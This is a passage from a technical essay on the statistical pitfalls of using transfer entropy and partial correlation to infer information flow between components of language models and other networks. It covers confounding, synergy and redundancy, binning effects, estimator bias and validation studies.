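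With slightly different weights, the fork reproduces that example exactly. The correlations there were 0.80 between X and Z, 0.80 between X and Y, and 0.82 between Z and Y. The fork gives the same three correlations if the weight of S is about 0.884 in X and 0.906 in both Z and Y. For jointly Gaussian variables, the variances and correlations determine the whole distribution apart from the averages. So no statistic computed from X, Y and Z can distinguish the fork from the real link, just as none could distinguish the two coin-toss systems.

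### How good the control has to be

For the fork with weights of 0.8 in X and Y, the partial correlation is

r(XY·Z) = 0.64(1 − q) / (1 − 0.64q)

The last column below gives the approximate number of independent prompts at which a 5 per cent significance test has an 80 per cent chance of reporting the false edge.

| Share of S that the control predicts (q) | Partial correlation | Bits | Prompts |
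|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 34 |
| 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 340 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 26,000 |

A graph built from plain correlations corresponds to the top row. *Looking Inside LLMs* builds its head graph this way and, following brain research, calls such correlations functional connectivity. Its similarity score transforms each canonical correlation and sums the results, so several weakly shared features can produce a strong edge. For example, five directions with a correlation of 0.2 score as much as one direction with a correlation of 0.77.

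Adding controls raises q. Five components like Z, with independent noise, together predict 90 per cent of S, and 56 predict 99 per cent. But the "noise" in a component is everything else in the prompt that affects it, and heads share much of that too. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well linear regression predicts one head from a few others, using about 30,000 tokens per model. With five reference heads, the regressions explained 76 per cent of the variance of the heads' keys on average. When the controls share their noise, q levels off below 1 however many the analyst adds.

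Even q = 0.99 is enough only because X and Y are noisy. If S accounts for 99 per cent of the variance in all three components, the partial correlation of X and Y given Z is 0.50, higher than before. Regressing Z out of X and Y removes S but adds Z's noise to both, and this shared noise makes up about half of each residual. So the control has to measure the feature much better than the source and target do. An analyst who reduces every head to one number in the same way has no reason to expect the control to be better.

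### More prompts make the false edge more certain

Statisticians call this problem residual confounding. When a control variable measures a common cause imperfectly, controlling for it leaves part of the cause's effect in place. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both increase on hot days. Over 120 days, their correlation was 0.49, and controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. Westfall and Yarkoni then controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt. These ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that the true temperature accounted for 40 per cent of their variance. The partial correlation was 0.33 and highly significant. (The formula for the fork gives 0.37 if sales and deaths track temperature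 equally well.) This false partial correlation was significant in 92 per cent of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation.

A larger sample doesn't help, because it makes the estimate more precise without moving it towards zero. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a test at the 5 per cent significance level would falsely detect a link. With 30 observations, correlations of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.4, the rate was 12 per cent. With 30,000 observations it was 76 per cent, even though they lowered the correlations to 0.2. With a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists conventionally accept, the rate still rose from 7 to 25 per cent.

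These sample sizes are small for a language model, which can process 100,000 prompts quickly. With that many independent prompts, the false partial correlation of 0.02 in the bottom row of the table would be more than five standard errors from zero. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which account for the control's measurement error. These models can keep the error rate near 5 per cent if their assumptions hold, or show how reliable the control would have to be for a link to remain after the correction. For a known feature such as a repeated name, an analyst could estimate q by checking how well the control set predicts that feature.

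### A hidden driver in a simulated molecule

Transfer entropy between time series can lead to the same error. Del Tatto, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) show this in *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* with two simulations, each of a particle moving at random over a landscape of valleys, a standard model of a molecule that switches between shapes. They recorded two of the particle's three coordinates, X and Y, and treated the third, Z, as unobserved. X distinguishes three valleys and Y only two, so X's present value helps predict Y's later value, while Y adds almost nothing to the long-range prediction of X.

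The two landscapes look identical to anyone who sees only X and Y. In one, Z has the same distribution in all three valleys. In the other, a fourth valley behind a higher barrier is visible in Z but not in X. Transfer entropy showed a similar one-way pattern from X to Y in both landscapes.

Del Tatto and colleagues then set X by hand to one outer valley or the other and compared the resulting distributions of Y. In the landscape without the hidden valley, the distributions differed for a long time, as expected from the transfer entropy. The difference faded much sooner in the landscape with the hidden valley. Setting Z there had a long-lasting effect on both X and Y, so over long periods Z was driving both.

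From this they conclude that one-way information transfer is necessary but not sufficient for a causal link. (Their discussion later calls it "only a sufficient condition", which contradicts their own result and is presumably a slip.) However, information transfer is not always necessary, since Ay and Polani's copying units influence each other while transfer entropy is zero.

They propose either intervening or recording enough variables that no unobserved driver remains, a condition known as causal sufficiency. A researcher can record everything in a neural network, but controlling for the whole residual stream leaves no transfer to measure. If the researcher controls for a summary of the stream instead, whatever the summary omits can act as the hidden Z did.

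### Rules for reading the scores

Mechanistic Validity gives conflicting advice on shared inputs. Its page on transfer entropy presents the measure as a way to distinguish real transmission from a correlation between two heads that read the same position in the residual stream. Its page on Granger causality warns that common inputs from the residual stream can confound that measure. Both pages note that the two measures are equivalent for Gaussian processes, so the warning must also apply to transfer entropy, at least in that case.

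The pages also list patterns of scores and what each one means. None of these readings is safe without further assumptions.

| Pattern | Mechanistic Validity's reading | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|---|
| High from X to Y, low from Y to X | Genuine flow from X to Y | The controls carry everything that X and Y share through common inputs |
| High in both directions | Shared input | X and Y do not influence each other |
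| High only at certain layer gaps | Information travels a characteristic distance | Heads that far apart do not simply read the same feature |
| Zero transfer, high mutual information | Common cause | The controls contain no mediator and do not fix the source or the target |
| High transfer, no effect of intervention | Confounding on one page, redundancy on another | No other component makes up for the loss, or else the link is real |

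A one-way score is weak evidence of information transfer because a fork also produces one whenever the shared signal reaches one component before the other. *Embedded Polygon Symbolic Transfer Entropy (EPSTE)* (2026) similarly warns that shared inputs or mediated pathways can create an apparent direction in brain recordings. The reverse score, from a late head to an early one, usually has no meaning, so any false edge between them is one-way.

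A shared input can produce a two-way score. Suppose S stays constant through a series and X and Y are each 0.8S plus new noise at every step. With one step of history, the target's previous value takes the place of Z in the fork, so transfer entropy is 0.12 bits in both directions. Two units in a recurrent network that influence each other can also produce high scores both ways. If the architecture rules out one direction, as it does between two token positions in a left-to-right model, a two-way score shows shared information, but there may also be real transfer in the permitted direction.

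The pattern in the last row has two possible explanations. The page with the second formula treats high transfer entropy without an interventional effect as a sign of confounding. The page on observational causal sensitivity treats a high score with little effect from knocking out the component as a sign that other components compensate for its removal. Either explanation can be correct, and the scores aren't evidence for one over the other.

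According to Mechanistic Validity, keeping only edges that recur across random subsamples controls the false discovery rate. This helps remove edges that arise by chance, but a shared feature is present in every subsample, so with a few hundred prompts, the false edge of 0.39 would pass the test nearly every time.

### Real links that shared variation hides

Shared variation can also make a real link look weak. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* derives the size of this loss for linear systems. It expresses Granger causality as the proportional increase in prediction error when the analyst leaves out the source, F, and compares it with how strongly the target would respond if the source varied by its usual amount on its own:

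F(Granger) = F(response) · (1 − ρ²)

where F(response) is the squared weight of the link times the source's variance, divided by the variance of the noise in the target. With only the target's own past as a control, ρ is the correlation between source and target. With more controls, ρ² becomes the share of the source's variance that all of them together predict.

In the earlier example with the real direct link, Z predicts 64 per cent of the variance in X, so the link's F value falls by 64 per cent. This lowers the link's value in bits from 0.34 to the measured 0.14.

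In brain scans of ten people at rest, the average loss was 39.4 per cent when the controls were the target network's own regions, and 73.0 per cent when they included all other regions. The response used for comparison came from a linear model fitted to the same scans, so these figures measure the difference between two calculations. No experiment on the brain confirmed them. In simulated sound waves, the loss fell from about 47 per cent to 1 per cent and then rose to 54 per cent as the waves became steadily more nonlinear. The loss depended on how closely measurements at different points varied together, which also fell and then recovered.

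Controlling for the shared feature S removes the false edge in the fork, but it also removes 64 per cent of the variance in X. If X did influence Y, the measured F would be only 36 per cent of the response. The loss is greater for heads that detect the feature better, and hardly anything would remain for a head whose activation depends almost entirely on whether a name repeats.

*Correlation-induced suppression* suggests dividing the Granger value by 1 − ρ² to recover the response. The correction becomes unstable as ρ approaches 1, and it assumes that the model includes every relevant variable. It would raise the estimate for the false edge in the fork from 0.12 to 0.19 bits. According to the paper's appendix, the Granger value can lie above or below the true response when some variables are missing.

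*Shortcomings of transfer entropy and partial transfer entropy* (2020) shows both false and missed links in simulations of a ten-variable system. Plain transfer entropy found all the true links but also many indirect and spurious ones. Partial transfer entropy, which also conditions on all the other variables, produced few false links but missed most of the real ones. Conditioning on only a few variables, chosen by their mutual information, worked best. The paper attributes the missed links to the difficulty of estimating many variables from limited data. The loss from correlation, by contrast, would remain even with unlimited data.

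### Checks that use only recordings

An analyst who suspects a particular feature can add it to the control set, for example as a label that is 1 when the prompt repeats a name. In the fork, this reduces the partial correlation from 0.39 to zero. Any score that remains could come from a real link, another shared feature or a finer version of the same one. For example, both heads might respond more strongly when the first occurrence of the name is close by, which a yes-or-no label would not capture. A score of zero doesn't rule out a link. X might detect the repeated name and pass exactly that information to Y, and controlling for the label would then remove the score even though the link is real.

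Using only prompts that repeat a name holds the feature constant, which removes its nonlinear effects as well as its linear ones. Regression can miss the nonlinear effects, for instance if a repeated name changes how strongly both heads respond to something else. But X may barely vary across these prompts, and the result applies only to prompts of that type. The analyst should choose the prompts by their text, because keeping only those that the model completes correctly amounts to controlling for a collider when the answer depends on both heads.

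Shuffling gives a baseline for judging the score. The usual procedure randomly reassigns the X values among all prompts. This removes the shared feature's effect along with any link, so a false edge differs from the baseline as clearly as a real one. Shuffling only among prompts with the same value of S preserves the feature's effect. In the fork, partial correlations after this shuffling centre on 0.39, the same as the observed value, so the analyst correctly finds no evidence of anything beyond the shared feature.

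A baseline is necessary in any case, because estimates from finite samples are biased upwards. According to *Transfer entropy for finite data* (2025), the overestimate is extreme when the data contain few examples of each combination of values. Splitting the prompts into groups makes this bias worse, but it affects the shuffled data too, so the comparison remains fair. Apart from breaking the relation between X and Y, the shuffle should change as little as possible, a principle that *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* recommends for time series. If X influences the control Z, for example, shuffling X breaks that relation too, so a difference between the real and shuffled scores may have nothing to do with Y.

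Varying the wording of the prompts can break accidental pairings between features. If prompts with a repeated name are always longer, a head that tracks length and a head that tracks repetition will appear linked until the set includes prompts where length and repetition vary separately. Mechanistic Validity's case study reports that the circuit in GPT-2 small holds for different names and for both orders of the two names, but that nobody has tested it systematically on natural text. Passing such a test wouldn't exclude a fork, because every prompt in that task repeats a name, and heads that respond to which name is repeated, or where, can share that information under any template.

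Another check is to compute scores for pairs of components with no path between them. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so any score between them must come from shared inputs or estimation error. If X and Y score no higher than such pairs typically do, their score gives little reason to infer a link. This baseline is imperfect because heads in the same layer read the same version of the stream and may have more in common than heads four layers apart. An analyst can keep the gap between layers by pairing the layer 5 head at a later token with the layer 9 head at an earlier one, since a left-to-right model has no path between them. But the head at the later token has access to more of the prompt, so this pair may share less than X and Y do at the same token. A score above either baseline could still come from an unusually strong shared feature.

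### Features that nobody has identified

The analyst can't add an unidentified feature to the controls, hold it constant or group prompts by it. New templates may happen to vary the feature, but the analyst wouldn't know if they did. Pairs without a path reflect unidentified features, but only those that the comparison pairs happen to share. There is no complete list of features to check for a language model.

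Even a complete list of input features would not show whether Y depends on X's output. The network is deterministic, so X's activation is a function of the prompt and therefore a feature of it. Y could depend on X's output, or other components could compute the same function and supply it to Y by another route. The recordings would be identical in both cases, on every possible set of prompts. To rule out the second case by statistical control, the analyst would have to hold that function constant, but then X would not vary and could not correlate with Y. Setting X's activation directly avoids this problem because it changes the head's output while the prompt stays the same.

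## Can the size of the estimate be read as an amount of information?

Even if an analyst has ruled out shared features and X really does influence Y, the score cannot be read as the amount of information X passes to Y. The score also depends on what the other sources contribute, how finely the analyst measures the activations, and how the estimator behaves with the available number of prompts. In the earlier worked example, X contributed to Y directly with a weight of 0.4, and the score was 0.14 bits. This does not show that X passes 0.14 bits to Y on an average prompt, and a link scoring 0.28 bits does not necessarily pass twice as much.

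### Information that needs both sources

James and colleagues define information flow from X to Y as information now in Y that was caused solely by X's past. They test transfer entropy against this definition in two small systems built on exclusive-or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

In one example, the series X is a fair coin flip at every step, the series Y starts with a fair coin flip, and each later value is Yₜ = Xₜ₋₁ XOR Yₜ₋₁. Neither X's past nor Y's past alone gives any information about Yₜ, but together they determine it. The transfer entropy from X to Y is therefore 1 bit, the entire entropy of Yₜ. But an analyst who started with X's past and then added Y's past would find that Y's past supplies the whole bit. James and colleagues conclude that the bit comes from both series jointly and that transfer entropy wrongly assigns it to X.

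In the other system, which resembles an example from Sun and colleagues, X and Y are independent series of fair coin flips that jointly determine a third series, Z. Because Zₜ = Xₜ₋₁ XOR Yₜ₋₁, the transfer entropy from each source to Z is zero, and a network drawn from these scores would show three unconnected nodes. Conditioning on the other source raises each score to 1 bit. The two scores then sum to 2 bits, although Z has only 1 bit of entropy.

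James and colleagues conjecture that Ay and Polani's interventional flow has the same problem, and the two-series system supports this. The flow from Xₜ₋₁ to Yₜ is zero if Yₜ₋₁ varies freely and 1 bit if the researcher holds it fixed. Intervening shows that X affects Y, but it doesn't determine how much of the bit should be attributed to X.

They don't object to transfer entropy as a measure of how much one series reduces uncertainty about another. In the two-series system, X's past does remove 1 bit of uncertainty about Yₜ once Y's past is known. They reject only the claim that this bit moved from X to Y.

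### What a control drops and what it adds

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, describes the problem more precisely. It splits the information that two sources provide about a target into four parts. Redundant information (R) is available from either source, unique information (U₁ or U₂) from only one of them, and synergistic information (S) only from both together:

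I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S
I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁
I(X₁;Y|X₂) = U₁ + S

Controlling for X₂ thus drops the redundant information and adds the synergistic information. If X₁ is the source's past and X₂ the target's past, transfer entropy is U₁ + S. In the XOR systems, S is 1 bit and the other parts are zero. Subtracting direct from total transfer gave −0.04 bits when two paths cancelled because the difference is R − S, which is negative when synergy exceeds redundancy.

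Redundancy can make a real source score zero. Suppose half the prompts are French, two heads each output 1 on French prompts and 0 on the rest, and a later component copies that signal. Each head shares 1 bit with the later component. But each head scores zero when the other is in the control set, so both links disappear from the map, whether the later component reads one head or both.

Small differences between the heads can change the scores a great deal. Suppose the later component copies the first head. When we control for the second head, the first head's score is 0.08 bits if the two heads match on 99 per cent of prompts, and 0.47 bits if they match on 90 per cent.

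### The dispute over unique information

James and colleagues think it natural to count only unique information as flow, but note that there is no broadly accepted way to measure it. The three mutual informations (one for each source and one for both together) are not enough to determine the four parts. In the toy network, A detects French, D detects questions, and B outputs 1 on French questions. A's score given D is 0.5 bits. If no part can be negative, A's unique information could be anything from 0 to 0.31 bits, and the rest of the 0.5 would be synergy.

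*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 proposed measures and finds no consensus on which is best. For the toy network, two of these measures give opposite extremes for A's unique information. Williams and Beer's original measure gives zero, because A and D provide equal amounts of information about each value of B. A measure by Griffith and colleagues counts information as redundant only if it is in a variable that can be determined from either source alone. Because A and D are independent, this measure gives A the full 0.31 bits.

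When the sources are two independent fair coins and the target is a copy of both, Williams and Beer's measure gives 1 bit of redundancy, although the coins have nothing in common. Critics responded that the measure compares how much information each source provides, not whether it is the same information. But Liardi and colleagues show that, with three or more sources, requiring zero redundancy in this case conflicts with requiring that no part be negative and that relabelling the values change nothing.

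*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves, without relying on this test case, that no decomposition can have all three of these properties of ordinary mutual information. Mutual information is never negative, it doesn't change when the values are relabeled, and it obeys a chain rule: the information about two targets equals the information about one plus the information about the other once the first is known.

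Any choice of measure therefore gives up some desirable property. According to Liardi and colleagues, a recent measure based on interventions gives non-zero unique information even to identical sources, so it would again detect the two French heads. However, each head's conditional score is still zero, so the measure must also assign synergy of the opposite sign to cancel the unique information.

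Unique information can miss a real link even where several definitions of it agree. For two jointly Gaussian sources and a target that is a single number, four of the measures set the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' mutual informations with the target. In the worked example with the direct weight of 0.4, X shares 0.74 bits with Y, and the intervening component Z shares about 0.8. The redundancy is therefore 0.74 bits, which leaves X with no unique information, and all 0.14 bits of the direct link's score are synergy.

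### When the source and the control determine the target

*The problem of infinite information flow* (Bian and Bollt, 2025) studies systems in which the source and the control together determine the target. In these systems, transfer entropy is zero if the control alone determines the target and infinite if the target still varies continuously once the control is known. It can be positive and finite only if knowing the control leaves a discrete set of possible values for the target.

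For example, let the source u and the control v be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Let the first target be the fractional part of u + v, and the second the fractional part of 100(u + v). Knowing u and v to two decimal places narrows the first target to a range of 0.02 but reveals nothing about the second. The transfer entropy is infinite in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

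When the source is a single head, the target usually also depends on parts of the input that neither the head nor the control captures, and this remaining variation keeps the Gaussian formula finite. But if the source is a whole layer and the control is a coarse summary, the source may determine the target completely. The transfer entropy is then infinite if the activations vary continuously.

A language model's inputs are discrete, so the transfer entropy over any finite list of prompts is finite, but it is not useful. Even a single control activation, recorded to enough digits, will usually differ on every prompt. No two prompts then share a control value, which makes the transfer entropy zero. The exact value is therefore infinite or zero, depending on whether the analyst treats the inputs as a continuum or a list.

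### What the number of bins does

To get a finite value above zero, analysts usually sort the activations into intervals, or bins. Bian and Bollt calculate the effect of this for the doubling map, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. Let the source be uniform, and divide the range into L equal bins. The target is equally likely to fall in any bin, so its entropy is log₂ L bits. Knowing the source's bin narrows the target to two bins, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The mutual information is therefore

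log₂ L − 1 = log₂(L/2)

This is 7.2 bits with 300 bins and 10.6 bits with 3,000, although the map hasn't changed. This example has no control variable, but the result also applies to transfer entropy, which is a conditional mutual information. Bian and Bollt show that conditional mutual information is an average, over the control's values, of the mutual information with the control fixed at each value.

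Binned scores can still rank some links, but only if the analyst uses the same bins for each link. A tripling map narrows the target to three of L bins, so it scores log₂(L/3) bits, or 6.6 bits with 300 bins. The doubling map scores 0.58 bits more at any fixed number of bins. But the tripling map with 3,000 bins scores 10.0 bits, more than the doubling map with 300.

Bian and Bollt conjecture a general formula for smooth maps that stretch distances everywhere or leave them unchanged. As the bins shrink, the binned mutual information approaches

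log₂(1/bin width) + h(target) − average of log₂|slope|

where h is differential entropy. Simulations with 300 bins fitted the formula well. They also showed that the input distribution matters, since concentrating the source in a narrow range lowered the score for the same map. For sine curves, which have flat stretches that break the formula's condition, the predicted values were less accurate. The score still fell as the curve gained oscillations, as Bian and Bollt expected.

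This ranking measures how many different source values lead to the same target value, not the weight of a link. Suppose the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the bins are 1/300 wide. The binned mutual information is then log₂ 300 = 8.2 bits whether the target is twice the source or ten times the source. The larger weight spreads the target over more bins, but it also spreads the values from each source bin over proportionally more target bins.

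### Noise in place of bins

Adding random noise to the target also makes the score finite. Bian and Bollt show that uniform noise of width ε gives log₂(1/ε) bits for the doubling map, the tripling map and a map that only shifts every value by a constant, so all three score 8.2 bits when ε = 1/300. The analyst here knows the source exactly, so only the noise is uncertain. The score now depends on an arbitrary noise level instead of an arbitrary bin width, and it no longer ranks the maps.

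The three maps get the same estimate because each gives a uniform target when the source is uniform. With added noise, the estimate can rank links that change the target's range. If the target is a weight times a continuous source, plus a little noise, doubling the weight raises the estimate by about 1 bit. The size of the estimate still depends on how much noise the analyst adds.

The dispute over *Opening the Black Box* shows how the effects of binning choices can be mistaken for findings. In a deterministic network, the binned mutual information between the input and a layer is the entropy of the layer's binned activations. Suppose a neuron's activations are spread evenly over 30 intervals, which gives 4.9 bits. If training pushes them into the two outermost intervals, half in each, the estimate falls to 1 bit, even though the neuron may not have lost any information. Goldfeld and colleagues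 traced the reported changes to this clustering. A study that computed transfer entropy from binned activations could report a fall in transfer entropy for the same reason.

### Estimating from a limited number of prompts

Even when the true value is finite, the estimate can be far from it. A binned estimate counts how many prompts fall into each combination of source, target and control bins. Suppose one control bin contains only two prompts, which differ in both source bin and target bin. Within that pair, the source predicts the target perfectly, so the pair contributes 1 bit even if there is no link. A control bin with only one prompt contributes nothing. As the analyst adds controls and each control bin holds fewer prompts, the false information grows at first, but eventually both it and any real information disappear from the estimate.

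When the source, the target and one control are each divided into 30 intervals, Barnett and Bossomaier's bias formula uses 29 × 29 × 30 = 25,230 extra coefficients. With 100,000 independent prompts and no link, the estimate averages about 0.2 bits, which is more than the value for the real direct link in the worked example.

Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid fixed bins. For each prompt, they find the distance to its k-th closest neighbour when they compare source, target and control together. They then count how many prompts lie within that distance when they compare only some of these variables. If the source and target depend on each other, prompts that are close in one will also tend to be close in the other, and the counts reflect this. A small k makes the estimate erratic, and a large k blurs the detail. Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter (2024), in *TREET*, name this trade-off between variance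 and bias as a weakness of nearest-neighbour and kernel methods. (Kernel methods estimate probabilities by smoothing over nearby observations.)

The trade-off gets worse with more dimensions because the nearest neighbours are farther away. For example, suppose 10,000 prompts are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. If the source, target and control are each one number, the cube has three dimensions, and a smaller cube that contains one prompt on average has sides of 0.05. If each is a GPT-2 small head with 64 numbers, there are 192 dimensions and the smaller cube has sides of 0.95, so the estimator averages over almost the whole range of every activation.

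Luxembourg and colleagues train transformers to make the estimate. Their method, TREET, uses a formula by Donsker and Varadhan for the divergence between two distributions P and Q, which measures how much they differ:

D(P‖Q) = maximum over functions f of { E_P[f] − ln E_Q[eᶠ] }

E_P and E_Q are averages over P and Q. One transformer learns the function f that best distinguishes the target's actual values, given both pasts, from random values in the same range. A second transformer does the same given only the target's own past. Subtracting the second divergence from the first gives the transfer entropy. If either transformer fails to find the best function, its divergence estimate is too low, so the transfer entropy estimate can be too high or too low.

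Luxembourg and colleagues prove that their transformer-based estimate converges to the true value with enough data from a stationary process. The proof assumes that the target has a probability density given both pasts. This assumption fails when the source and the control determine a continuous target, and the divergence is then infinite. They report that errors grow with the number of dimensions. In a test on a communication channel whose noise partly repeats after 100 steps, the estimated capacity was off by 5.0 per cent when the transformer could use 130 steps and by 26.9 per cent when it could use only 90.

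Luxembourg and colleagues also applied TREET to heart and breathing data from a patient with sleep apnea, taken from the same time-series competition as the recording Schreiber used. Schreiber had found more transfer from heart to breath over a wide range of resolutions, but they found more from breath to heart at every history length they tried. They used a different estimator and also counted the source's present value, so the estimator alone may not explain the reversal. But if two reasonable analyses can disagree about which direction is stronger, there is little reason to trust the number of bits from either.

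### What shuffling can correct

The shuffling described in the previous section also gives the scores to expect when there is no link, provided the analyst shuffles only among prompts with similar control values. Repeating the shuffle many times gives a null distribution of scores. If only 1 per cent of them are at least as high as the observed score, chance and the estimator's bias are unlikely to explain that score.

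Subtracting the average shuffled score from the observed one corrects the size only roughly, because the bias changes when there is a real link. In the example with 30 intervals and 100,000 prompts, the shuffled scores average about 0.2 bits. If the target copies the source, and the source is spread evenly over the intervals and independent of the control, most combinations of intervals never occur. The estimate is then very close to the true 4.9 bits, and subtracting 0.2 would make it less accurate.

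Mapping a whole network with shuffling also takes a lot of computation. With 9,504 pairs of heads and the strict correction for multiple tests, the analyst needs at least 190,079 shuffles per pair for any link to pass, or about 1.8 billion estimates in total. Binned counts need little enough computation to make this conceivable, but TREET would have to train its transformers again for each shuffle.

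### Which comparisons are legitimate

The safest comparison is between a score and the scores from shuffled versions of the same data, which tests for dependence beyond what the controls and the estimator's bias explain. An analyst can also rank several sources for the same target if the prompts, control set, bins and number of dimensions are the same. If one head scores 0.5 bits and another 0.1, and shuffling gives similar baselines for both, the first removes more of the uncertainty about the target that remains after the controls. The target may still rely just as much on the second head, because a near copy of that head in the control set would lower its score.

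Scores can be added only if each source's control set includes the sources already counted. In the toy network, A provides 0.31 bits about B, and D then provides another 0.5 bits, for a total of 0.81, which is B's entropy. If the analyst starts with D, D provides 0.31 bits and A provides 0.5. The order changes each component's share but not the total.

Equal scores can mean different things for different targets. A score of 0.3 bits accounts for most of the uncertainty in a target with 0.4 bits of entropy left after conditioning on the controls, but little of it in a target with 5 bits left. If the activations take only a few values, the analyst can divide each score by the target's remaining entropy and compare the shares. This doesn't work for continuous activations, because differential entropy changes with the units and can be negative. For linear relations, the squared partial correlation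 is a better choice because it is a share of variance and doesn't depend on units or bins.

Scores from different sets of prompts are comparable only if the components vary to a similar extent in both. Suppose a head outputs 1 on one prompt in 1,000 and 0 on the rest. The entropy of its output is 0.011 bits, so no score from it can be higher, even if an output of 1 always determines the model's answer. On a set where it outputs 1 on half the prompts, the same head could score up to 1 bit.

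## Do these measures agree with known wiring and with interventions?

In one test on small simulated networks with known logic, transfer entropy was positive for 70 to 81 per cent of the real links, but more than half of the positive scores were for links that didn't exist. Partial correlation detects links well in simulated brain scans but doesn't give their direction. Several studies compare interventions in trained networks with measures related to transfer entropy and partial correlation, but not with these two measures themselves.

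### Evolved networks with known logic

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, used artificial brains of 16 neurons, each either 0 or 1 at every time step. Logic gates read two neurons and set the next state of another. Simulated evolution produced networks for two tasks. In motion detection, the network uses two sensors to tell which way an object is moving. In sound localization, it uses the difference in arrival time at two "ears" to tell which of five directions a sound comes from. Out of 100 attempts at each task, 98 produced a perfect network for motion detection and 71 for sound localization.

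They recorded every neuron on every possible input, computed transfer entropy between all pairs with one step of history, and counted any value above zero as a link. They used the gates and the logic table of the whole network to work out which neurons actually affect which.

| Average per network | Motion detection | Sound localization |
|---|---|---|
| Real links found | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| False links | 15.2 | 34.4 |
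| Share of real links found | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| Share of absent links counted as real | 6.4% | 15.0% |

Of the links with a positive score, about 54 per cent were false in motion detection and 62 per cent in sound localization. The percentages in the last row look low only because most of the 256 possible links are absent.

Some false links ran backwards, from effect to cause. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami point out that a periodic signal can produce these, as the fixed cycle of prompts did in the toy network. They attribute the missed links to gates such as XOR. They also calculated how much of each gate's output entropy is left out by the transfer entropies from its separate inputs. The shortfall is 0.19 bits for an AND gate with two independent fair inputs and 1 bit for XOR. Among gates that the task needed, it averaged 0.25 bits per gate in motion detection and 0.34 in sound localization. They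 conclude that the accuracy of transfer entropy depends on the task, because different tasks favour different gates.

That explains errors in the size of the scores better than it explains the results in the table. Both inputs of an AND gate score above zero, so both count as found despite the shortfall. Sound localization had the larger shortfall per gate, yet a higher share of its real links was found. The two tasks differed most in their false links, which the gate calculation doesn't cover.

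Better recordings would not have removed the errors, because the neurons had no noise, the recordings included all of them, and one step of history was the correct length. But Tehrani-Saleh and Adami controlled only for the target's own past. Their result is evidence against pairwise transfer entropy, but it doesn't show how well transfer entropy would have done if they had also controlled for other neurons.

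### From a few nodes to networks of spiking neurons

*Using Transfer Entropy to Understand Information Flow and Connectivity in Neural Networks*, the Chicago thesis, first tested transfer entropy on models in which each node represents the average firing rate of a group of neurons. Transfer entropy matched the direction of the wiring between two nodes. With four nodes, nearest-neighbour estimates of transfer entropy still matched the wiring, but the linear Gaussian version added false links.

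One three-node network had significant transfer entropy from node 1 to nodes 2 and 3, although node 1 was not wired to either. All three nodes received some of the same noise, so node 1's past gave information about node 2, which did influence node 3. The transfer entropy from node 1 to node 3 controlled only for node 3's past, so it included this information. In a simplified linear version, the false transfer rose with the shared noise to a maximum, then fell as noise dominated the system.

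With ten nodes, both estimators gave false links and missed real ones. Real links still tended to have higher scores, so the thesis recommends comparing scores rather than testing whether each one differs from zero.

Transfer entropy failed to distinguish connected from unconnected pairs of single neurons in balanced networks, where strong excitation and inhibition cancel on average and each neuron fires almost at random. The thesis suggests that each neuron contributes too little to another's input for the measure to detect.

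Averaging over groups of neurons recovered some of the structure. In a two-layer network, transfer was higher from the first layer to the second, matching the wiring. However, group averages did not always follow connection density. In a network with two clusters of excitatory neurons, connections were denser within clusters, but transfer appeared greater between them.

A late attention head in a language model also reads from a residual stream that many earlier components have added to. If each component supplies only a small part of what the head responds to, individual links may be as hard to detect as they were between spiking neurons. Grouping heads might help, but the result would no longer show which head passes information to which.

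### Partial correlation in simulated brain scans

Partial correlation has a longer record of such tests in brain imaging. The FMRIB Analysis Group's *NetSim*, which accompanies a 2011 article, provides 28 simulations of functional MRI (fMRI) recordings from networks with known links. On good data, partial correlation was among the most sensitive methods for detecting links. Methods based on time lags, such as Granger causality, performed very poorly. Finding a link's direction was harder than detecting the link.

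The poor result for lag-based measures probably doesn't apply to neural networks. An fMRI scan records slow changes in blood oxygen, which blur the order of events between neurons. Activations don't have this blur, and the order of the layers gives the direction of any link that partial correlation finds.

More worryingly, the group also found that defining the nodes by brain regions that did not match the functional units was "extremely damaging" to the estimated networks. An analyst who treats each attention head as one node and reduces its output to one number could make the same mistake if the head performs several functions.

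*Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* later used the same simulator with larger and more complicated networks, adding feedback loops and four models based on the wiring of macaque brains. It introduced two methods that infer direction from non-Gaussian features of the signal, which partial correlation ignores.

Schmittmann, Jahfari and colleagues (2015), in *Making Large-Scale Networks from fMRI Data*, simulated networks of 2,000 nodes. Plain correlation represented the wiring poorly because it did not separate direct from indirect links. A version of partial correlation that favours sparse networks did better, but had trouble with hubs, which are nodes with many links. A transformer component whose output feeds many later components would be a hub.

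### Information flow and pruning

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, asked whether a measure computed from recordings can predict the effect of pruning, which removes a connection by setting its weight to zero. Their measure follows a chosen message M, such as the correct label, through the network. The flow at a neuron V is

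F(V) = max over V′ of I(M ; X(V) | X(V′))

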